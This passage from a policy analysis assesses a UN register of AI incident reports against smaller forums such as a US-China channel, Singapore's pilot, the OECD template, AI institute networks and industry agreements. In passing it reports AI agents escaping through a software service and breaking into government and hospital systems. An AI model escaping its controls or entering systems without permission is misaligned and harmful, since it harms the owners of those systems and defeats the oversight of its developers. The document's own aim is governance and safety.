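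None of this commits China to reporting its own failures. In the speech, Ma asked for accountability mechanisms and consensus-based standards, and also attacked technological barriers, a clear reference to American export controls. A government can support a UN role for those reasons and still not report an escaped AI agent in Hangzhou. The second column of the model's results depends on China reporting as fully as everyone else, which may be the model's most optimistic assumption.

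If most of the register's reports came from China, that would also confirm what the AI Action Plan said about Chinese influence. American officials would have another reason to stay away, and some American allies might become uneasy too.

### What the model leaves out

A country's computing power is a poor measure of how much information it has about incidents. People use frontier models everywhere, so a country with few data centres can have many incidents, and a hacked ministry has its own logs. But the American share of what is known about frontier failures may be higher than 75 per cent. The main cases of 2026 all involved American companies, partly because those companies disclosed more than others did.

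Exposure would also harm some states more than others. Australia would have exposed very little of its own conduct, apart from some weak security, by reporting that OpenAI's agents had got into its Medicare statistics service. Most countries have no frontier developer and would report mainly as victims. For them *c* may be close to zero, and they would keep reporting even if the pool held only a tenth of the world's information. The collapse shown in the table is more plausible for the few states with companies to protect.

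If the United States did not take part, the register would most likely contain many accounts of damage but few of causes. It would still be useful for counting incidents and rating their severity, but much less useful for shared learning, because it would lack the developers' records.

The first report that an agent escaped through a software service teaches developers more than the tenth, so a quarter of the information could carry well over a quarter of the value. It could also carry less, because the missing American reports might be the ones other developers most need. American companies build many of the most capable systems, and other developers will probably meet the same failures later.

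A more serious omission is free-riding. The model assumes that a state gets the benefit *r × b* only if it reports. If every member can read the register without contributing, a selfish government will read everyone else's reports and send none, and American participation would not change that. Restricting access to states that contribute could address this, but it would shut out poor countries with weak reporting laws, which a universal system is supposed to help. The IAEA's trafficking database has no such restriction and has lasted three decades, although most of its members reported nothing in 2025. At least some governments evidently report for reasons the model does not include, such as habit, professional pride or wanting help when they need it.

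The model also does not show how a register would begin. Before anyone reports, *r* is zero, so no state with anything to lose would go first. Governments often solve this problem with a treaty that takes effect only once enough of them have joined. An AI treaty could require that its members together have, say, half the world's leading computing power, but on the Panel's figures the United States could then block the treaty by not joining.

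Notification doesn't fit the model. A government that warns Kenya that an AI agent is attacking its hospitals gains nothing from a pool of reports, but it may send the warning out of decency or because it would want one in return. A single warning can be valuable even if the sender's neighbours report nothing. American absence would still matter, because the American government or an American company would often be the first to know.

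Finally, the model assumes that the United States only stays away, but it might also threaten countries that report. Romero and Patrick describe how, in October 2025, Trump threatened countries with tariffs and higher port fees if they supported a plan to limit greenhouse gases from shipping. Members of the International Maritime Organization were about to decide on the plan, and they postponed the decision. Similar threats over AI would raise the cost of reporting for everyone else. In the version of the model where *c* starts at 2, an increase to 3 would end the system.

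But Washington has not made such threats over the Scientific Panel. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel along with Russia and China, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Voting for a panel of scientists is much easier for a government than reporting its own companies' failures, so the vote shows that governments will openly disagree with Washington about AI, but not how much they would sacrifice to do so.

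### Reports that leave without Washington's consent

American companies that sell in Europe already have reporting duties there, and OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach without needing the American government's approval. The second step of the argument is therefore wrong to assume that information from American companies can leave the country only through the government.

Even a modest leak of this kind would change the result in the model. Suppose exposure costs 4, the United States reports nothing, and a share *s* of American incident information reaches the pool by some other route. The share of all information in the pool is then

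**r = 0.25 + 0.75 × s**

Reporting continues if *r* is at least 0.4, which requires *s*, the share of American information that arrives without the American government's help, to be at least 0.2.

However, the information has to reach the pool, and the EU would probably need a new legal basis to pass its reports to the UN. Incidents that companies announce on their own websites don't help much, because a government can read about them without joining the pool.

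Companies could also report directly to a UN body, and some have shown interest in the UN even when their government has not. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the Global Dialogue, which the United States skipped. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for secure channels at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, so that governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. At the same meeting, the Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.

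Even a fifth may be too high an estimate. Altman did not say that the channels should run through the UN. Meta used the Dialogue's launch to recommend the American AI Action Plan to other countries, so a company that attends a UN event will not necessarily defy the White House. Companies that report voluntarily also choose which reports to send. If the UN received a fifth of the incidents, it might still get almost none of the embarrassing details, and so less than a fifth of the information.

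### Opposition to the UN or to sharing at all

None of the American speeches described here mentions incident reports. Kratsios and Trump attacked "global governance", "centralized control" and a "globalist scheme", but a system that only receives and circulates reports need not be any of these. In 2025, Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* summarized the US position as believing that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies.

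The administration does cooperate with other governments on AI when it can choose the partner and the terms. It has even agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. American governments have moved sensitive work out of the UN before. Patrick and Zaritsky recall that in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the Biden administration helped launch a substitute outside the UN.

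The First Committee statement suggests that the United States might accept some incident reporting through the UN if it were treated as cybersecurity. The speech called UN control of AI counterproductive, but it also said it was important for member states to keep promoting a secure cyberspace through that committee. Many AI incidents are also cyber incidents, and a warning about the Hugging Face breach could have gone out as a cybersecurity alert that didn't mention AI governance.

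A directory of cybersecurity contacts would work for notification but poorly for pooled learning, because it is not designed to collect findings about how companies train their models. The American record is mixed even on cybersecurity, since the January withdrawals included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their defences.

The vote on the Scientific Panel is the best evidence that the United States objects to more than UN authority. It opposed a committee that only summarises published research, so it is unlikely to welcome an office that collects unpublished facts about American companies.

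On this evidence, the administration opposes dealing with AI through the UN, even if the UN would have little power, but does not oppose exchanging incident information as such. While that lasts, the sceptics are right that the American government would not take part in any UN register with "AI" in its name. Their argument is weaker for a technical agency the United States still belongs to, or for an existing cyber channel.

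### Whether the opposition would last

American policy was very different as recently as December 2024. A United Nations transcript records that the United States used its presidency of the Security Council that month to call a meeting on AI, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair. Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for its leadership, including on the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in the same chamber.

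Party alone does not explain the hostility, either. Trump now denounces globalist schemes, but CSIS points out that his first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, in 2020. Neither project, though, was run by the UN or carried much obligation.

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. The current members of the Scientific Panel serve until 11 February 2029, so the Assembly will choose their successors at about the time a new president takes office. That president could quickly reverse the American position on the Panel, because doing so would not require a new law.

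A binding duty to report would be much harder to get from any administration. Romero and Patrick stress that the United States has always been selective about international commitments, because it wants freedom of action, has alternatives that other countries lack, and makes treaties difficult to ratify. The second Trump administration differs from its predecessors mainly in how hostile it is. A friendlier president might send voluntary reports to the UN but still be unable or unwilling to ask the Senate for a treaty.

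Voluntary cooperation would also be easy to undo. Trump decided to leave the Paris climate agreement and the WHO in his first term, Joe Biden reversed both decisions, and Trump began leaving both again on the day he returned to office. Other governments considering a reporting system that depends on American participation would have to allow for similar reversals.

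## Smaller forums compared with a universal one

Governments can exchange AI incident reports without the UN, and by December 2026 several were preparing to. The United States and China had agreed on a bilateral channel, Singapore had proposed a voluntary pilot, and the OECD had published a common reporting template. Government AI institutes and AI companies also had networks that could carry reports. If one of these worked well, the case for a UN system would be much weaker, whatever happened to American policy after 2029.

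### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that China and the United States held no official talks on AI for more than two years after May 2024, while incidents involving frontier systems grew more common. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations.

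The incident channel resulted from Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI" in both places. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two terms may mean the same thing. But an American official who took the phrase literally might think the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

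Neither announcement defines an incident, names the office that will run the channel, or sets a deadline for sending or answering an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that these details were still not public seven weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description, saying that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Under that description, Beijing would warn Washington if a Chinese company's agent escaped. It is less clear who would send the warning if criminals in a third country misused a Chinese open-weight model.

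The channel also has a weak legal basis. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but they announced no such document for AI incidents.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* sets out possible terms for a smaller forum. Each government would report within 48 hours, through existing secure contact points, if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The report would briefly cover the failure, its impact, whether the system was contained and what would happen next. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, with no penalties, and a group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

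The events at Hugging Face expose two weaknesses in these terms. The 48-hour period runs from the incident, so it would have expired on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. Because every trigger requires harm, the escapes of May and June would not have counted. By contrast, the financial threshold is so low that an ordinary software failure at a bank could exceed it.

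The November dialogue has produced little that bears on this. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports nothing from him about the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit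 in Miami in mid-December.

A channel may still be useful even if governments haven't agreed on what should trigger its use. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, but only in 1971 did they promise to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Without shared criteria, however, two governments could mistake a technical failure for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche argued in an article that EconoTimes summarised.

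### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October 2026, Norway and Finland hosted an online leaders' meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. There, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) gives his reasoning. He said that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also encounter serious failures and near misses, which existing rules may not require anyone to report.

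The participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, and consider a wider system only after finding out what works. Wong took aviation as the model because airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes.

Participation in the proposed pilot would be voluntary, and any exchange would have to respect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said experts from interested countries would continue the talks. They set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

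The most useful part of Wong's idea is that reports would come from users, who do not need a developer's permission to describe what happened to them. If an agent deleted files at ministries in four countries, each ministry might blame a careless employee, while somebody reading all four reports would suspect the model. But users rarely have the records that would explain the agent's behaviour. Some victims, like the Australian agencies over the summer, cannot report an incident because they do not know it happened.

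### The OECD's template and the government institutes

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can adopt this common approach and still adapt their response to their own laws, and policymakers can use the results to identify high-risk systems and compare harms across very different settings. The framework does not require anyone to fill it in or submit it to anyone. It could still save other forums a lot of work, because Singapore's pilot would have to begin by agreeing on this kind of list. Using it would also fit Wong's request that countries build on existing efforts.

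Unlike the OECD, the government AI institutes employ staff to test frontier models. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union founded an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have tested models together to see whether their methods give the same results. The British and American institutes have also examined some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

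An institute with that access can be the first outsider to see a failure, as Britain's was when it reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Its staff would understand a technical report from a foreign colleague without much explanation. A UN secretariat would have to hire from the small pool of people with this expertise.

However, members of the network have no duty to send each other incident reports, and its founders did not create it for that purpose. Institutes also depend on companies' goodwill. One that told nine foreign counterparts about a developer's embarrassing failure might not get early access to the next model. Politics has also affected the network. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, after the change of administration, and the network did the same at the end of that year. The founding members did not include China, and Kenya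 was the only one from Africa.

### Sharing among companies

Rival developers exchange safety information under a Frontier Model Forum agreement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members announced that they had all signed the agreement.

Other developers are the best people to receive the most dangerous details. An engineer who finds a jailbreak can send the exact wording to engineers at five other companies, who can test it the same afternoon without involving a foreign ministry. A forum of governments is unlikely to be as fast or as precise. But each company decides what to send. It is not publicly known, for example, whether OpenAI told its competitors in June that agents were escaping through the service that supplied their software. Competition law may also make companies cautious,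 since regulators watch closely when rivals exchange plans.

Nuclear operators have taken this model much further. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to share operating experience. Operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Its members run nearly all the world's commercial reactors, including those in Russia and China. They send teams to inspect one another's plants and keep the findings confidential.

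WANO is good evidence that competitors from hostile countries can be frank with each other when governments aren't present. But nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to be frank, because a serious accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them. An AI company might instead hope to win customers from a rival whose agents had misbehaved. WANO also works alongside national regulators and the IAEA, and was never meant to warn the public or foreign governments.

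### The forums side by side

No forum has yet handled a major AI incident under agreed rules, so the entries below are estimates based on how each forum is set up. The last row assumes a UN register with a duty desk, like the one the IAEA runs for nuclear accidents.

| Forum | Speed | Access to company information | Protection of hazardous detail | Exposure to politics | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
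| US–China channel | Possibly minutes once staffed; no response time published | Whatever each government obtains from its own companies | Only two holders, but each is the other's main rival | Very high | The other 191 UN members |
| Singapore's pilot | No start date; better suited to lessons than alerts | Little, since users would supply many of the reports | Promised, not yet designed | Moderate | Any country that does not volunteer; 171 UN members were not at the meeting |
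| OECD framework | Carries no messages | None of its own | Depends on who uses the form | Low | Nobody is barred from using it |
| Network of AI institutes | Days, if members chose to share | Good in a few countries, with the companies' consent | Good, because recipients are small technical teams | Moderate | China and most developing countries |
| Company agreement | Possibly hours | The best of any forum | Good, because recipients can fix the problem | Low, but commercial rivalry is strong | Governments, victims and developers that have not signed |
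| UN register | Hours for an alert; years to create | Whatever national laws collect and allow abroad | Needs tiers of access | High | Very few, though probably Taiwan |

The forums with the best information include the fewest victims. Companies know why their agents misbehaved, but a hospital in Jakarta harmed by those agents is not part of the companies' agreement. The hospital could report the incident to Singapore's pilot, but the pilot's staff might never learn the cause.

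The American–Chinese channel could help the most in an emergency, because each government has legal power over companies that could stop a dangerous system, but it is also the most fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and that analysts thought the new curbs would test a fragile détente. In the interview in which he praised the military agreement, Bessent also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. An official in Beijing could reasonably wonder how Bessent would use a confidential report about a Chinese model.

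### Which objections are really about the UN

Most of the argument about private companies applies to every forum made up of governments. Under California's law, for instance, Japan's AI institute is no better placed than the UN to receive a report. The main exception is the European rule that favours foreign regulators over international bodies, though European legislators could amend it.

Moving reports to a smaller forum would not help anyone notice incidents sooner either. For the UNCTADstat scans, detection took up an estimated 97 per cent of the delay in the faster system, and only the remaining days depend on who relays the message. A small forum is quicker mainly because fewer governments have to agree before it can start. Even that advantage has limits, since two governments announced a channel in September and had not told the public by December what it was for.

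The risk of hazardous detail leaking rises with the number of governments that hold the document. If each holder has the same invented 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent for the American–Chinese channel, about 20 per cent for a group of 22 countries and 86 per cent for the UN's full membership. A small group that gives every member everything is therefore much less likely to leak than a UN register that does the same, but it has no such advantage over a register that sends the dangerous part to nobody.

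Those who report incidents will fear accusation in any forum where a rival can read the reports. Fights between blocs over a mandate, a budget or a consensus text are a problem in forums with many members. American hostility, the shortage of money and the lingering effects of past disputes are problems specific to the UN.

Sceptics tend to confuse objections to the UN with objections to universal membership. A new organisation in Geneva, open to every state but unconnected to the UN, might avoid the American objection and the UN's unpaid bills. It would still have hostile members, voting blocs and nearly 200 governments that could leak information. Many complaints about the UN are complaints about universal membership, and anyone who makes them has to explain what should happen to the countries a smaller forum excludes.

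### What people asked for in September 2026

Several people who knew the incidents well called for international reporting that month. Four of them spoke at the Security Council meeting of 23 September, and Xinhua reported what each wanted. The last column gives an assessment of whether a government could meet each request without a UN system.

| Who | Request | Does it need a UN system? |
|---|---|---|
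| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism | No, although a mechanism shared by all states would come close to one |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new threats | No |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A notification system for incidents that matter to global security | No, but it would need wide membership |
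| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did | No; national laws could require it |
| 22 countries and the European Commission | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members should consider creating an international institution | Not for the reports; probably for the institution |
| UNCTAD | Mandatory reporting | No; national laws could require it |
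| China | The UN as the main channel for governing AI | Yes, but for governance in general |

None of the four speakers at the Council is reported to have named a UN office that would receive the reports. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that this would require international cooperation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Countries could just as easily cooperate in this way through the network of institutes, so supporters of a UN register who cite these speeches overstate the backing they have.

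Delangue's request goes further than the others. A full trace would give investigators much of what they need to find a cause, unlike a one-paragraph report under California's law. It could contain the login details an agent stole and the commands it used to break in, so publishing it before the victim had fixed the flaw would be reckless. It would make more sense to send the whole trace to a few investigators and publish an edited version later.

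The declaration by the 22 countries is the most important of these requests because governments made it. They issued it on 21 September and mentioned the sharing of reports together with the possible new institution, but did not say that the institution should handle the sharing. The same group met again in October, when Wong proposed the pilot.

On 28 September a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He did not say that China would report incidents to the UN, and the only arrangement for reporting AI incidents that China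 agreed to that month was the one with the United States.

In July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, inspired by bodies such as the IAEA, ICAO or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA and ICAO run incident reporting systems but the climate panel doesn't, so his remark left open whether the new entity would have one.

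### The countries with no seat

The best argument for a universal body is that an AI incident can harm a country that belongs to no other forum. Suppose an agent built in China breaks into the customs system of a small Pacific state. If the American–Chinese channel worked perfectly, China would tell the United States. The institutes might hear about it from a colleague, and the company might warn other developers, but nobody in these forums would have a duty to tell the customs office. Even Australia, a rich ally of the United States whose prime minister could raise the matter in New York, had to wait weeks for news of its own case.

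The first sign of a new problem may also appear in such a country, on a badly defended server that no developer would think to check, and a forum that doesn't take reports from the server's owner will miss it. A universal body could also follow up the sign, as the World Health Organization did with COVID-19, because it would have the standing to ask any member government for an explanation.

Common definitions become more valuable as more countries use them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts from twelve countries, describes how existing definitions vary. They differ over near misses, some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that worked as its maker intended, and some include slow social effects such as lost jobs. If Singapore's pilot counted near misses and another forum did not, a country in both would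 file different figures with each, and nobody could add them together. The account recommends shared incident repositories so that countries can monitor incidents across borders, though it does not claim that all the participants agreed.

The same experts noticed that developers understand how a model behaves and the businesses that deploy it see how it affects people, but confidentiality clauses in their contracts often stop them from sharing what they know. A repository that took reports from both could combine their accounts of an incident, but the national laws behind it would first have to override those clauses.

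Governments could agree on a shared scale for rating AI incidents without setting up a register of reports. Nuclear safety already has such a scale. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a scale that rates nuclear events from 1 to 7, and more than sixty countries came to use it. When Japan rated Fukushima at level 7, the same as Chernobyl, a minister in any country could tell roughly how bad the accident was. The scale is voluntary, and each country rates its own events.

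A universal body would also make it simpler to warn many countries at once. Linking every pair of the UN's 193 members directly would take 193 × 192 ÷ 2, or 18,528 channels, while linking each member to a central office would take 193. The practical difference is smaller, because most countries build no frontier models and would have little to announce. If the United States and China were the only senders, they would need 383 channels to reach each other and every other member. That is still far more than two governments are likely to maintain, and a small state would have to work out on its own how to reach the right person in Washington.

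For short alerts, the UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents already provides part of such a hub.

### Publishing the findings or warning victims directly

Supporters of small forums can reply that outsiders don't need a seat if they can read the results. This is largely right for lessons that are no longer dangerous to share. For example, any developer can learn from the Scientific Panel's brief. If the 22 countries ran a pilot and published the findings, a ministry elsewhere would get much of the benefit at no cost.

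Publishing an incident report works badly while the flaw behind it is still unfixed, so someone would have to warn the governments of possible victims privately. A forum of 22 members would have contacts in only 22 governments.

Outsiders also can't see what a smaller forum leaves out. If it published ten incidents, a reader in Jakarta could not know whether members had reported eleven or fifty, or whether a powerful member had asked the others to drop the worst one. A universal register could omit incidents too, but every state would be entitled to ask about a gap. Some forums would lose their purpose if they published. For example, American and Chinese officials may tell each other things because nobody else will hear them.

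Warning victims directly is better than reporting incidents to the UN. A law that gave a company 72 hours to tell the owner of any system its agents had entered would have helped Services Australia more than a register in Geneva.

Governments sometimes warn even their enemies without going through the UN. American officials said they had privately alerted Iran before a bombing in Kerman in January 2024, and Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. Neither warning prevented the attack, and Vladimir Putin had publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail a few days before the concert hall attack. Moscow might have taken the same message more seriously from an organisation it belonged to, although that is only a guess.

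Warning victims directly requires knowing who they are. OpenAI could use its records to list the sites its agents had reached. Nobody could make such a list for a worm running on copies of an open-weight model, or for a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. In those cases the sender has to warn everyone who might be at risk, so a contact list that covers every country is useful.

### Starting small and widening later

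Wong wants to test reporting in a small group before considering a wider framework, and others have suggested similar routes. The proposal for American–Chinese reporting ends with an international institute taking over coordination. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, recommend in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that a few countries run cross-border regulatory experiments and share the results openly while the UN develops a common baseline for safety. They also want a trust fund so that poorer governments can afford to take part.

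Nuclear incident reporting began in a smaller forum and then expanded. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started an exchange of incident reports among its members in the early 1980s. In 1983 the IAEA extended it to its members with nuclear power programmes, and the two agencies now run the system together. The first countries had worked out what a useful report looked like before the others joined, and the new participants got the same access as the founders.

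On cybercrime, by contrast, governments ended up with two overlapping treaties instead of one small agreement that widened. The Council of Europe opened a cybercrime convention in 2001 and invited countries outside Europe to join. About eighty countries eventually joined. Russia refused, partly because it objected to a clause on access to data across borders, and China and India also stayed out. Russia then promoted a rival treaty at the UN, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

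Newcomers to the nuclear exchange only had to share technical reports, while countries that joined the cybercrime convention had to change their criminal law to match rules others had written. Singapore's pilot looks more like the nuclear exchange, because it would be voluntary and concerns categories and forms. It could still come to resemble the cybercrime convention if the founders settled the definition of an incident among themselves and then presented it to China as finished.

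The founders could lower that risk with little effort. They could publish draft categories for any government to comment on, accept reports from victims in non-member countries from the first day, and promise to warn any country in danger, whether or not it had joined. A country that had already received a useful warning would have a practical reason to join.

The American–Chinese channel would be harder to widen, because adding a third government would change what the first two were willing to say. The two could instead agree to warn any other country if either learned of a danger to it, though neither has publicly offered to do so.

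The next session of the UN's Global Dialogue, due in May 2027, would be a good time for the 22 countries to show other countries a tested set of categories. Costa Rica has asked states to make progress on compatible reporting before then. But the pilot would have to start within weeks to have any results by May, and its experts do not yet have a timetable.
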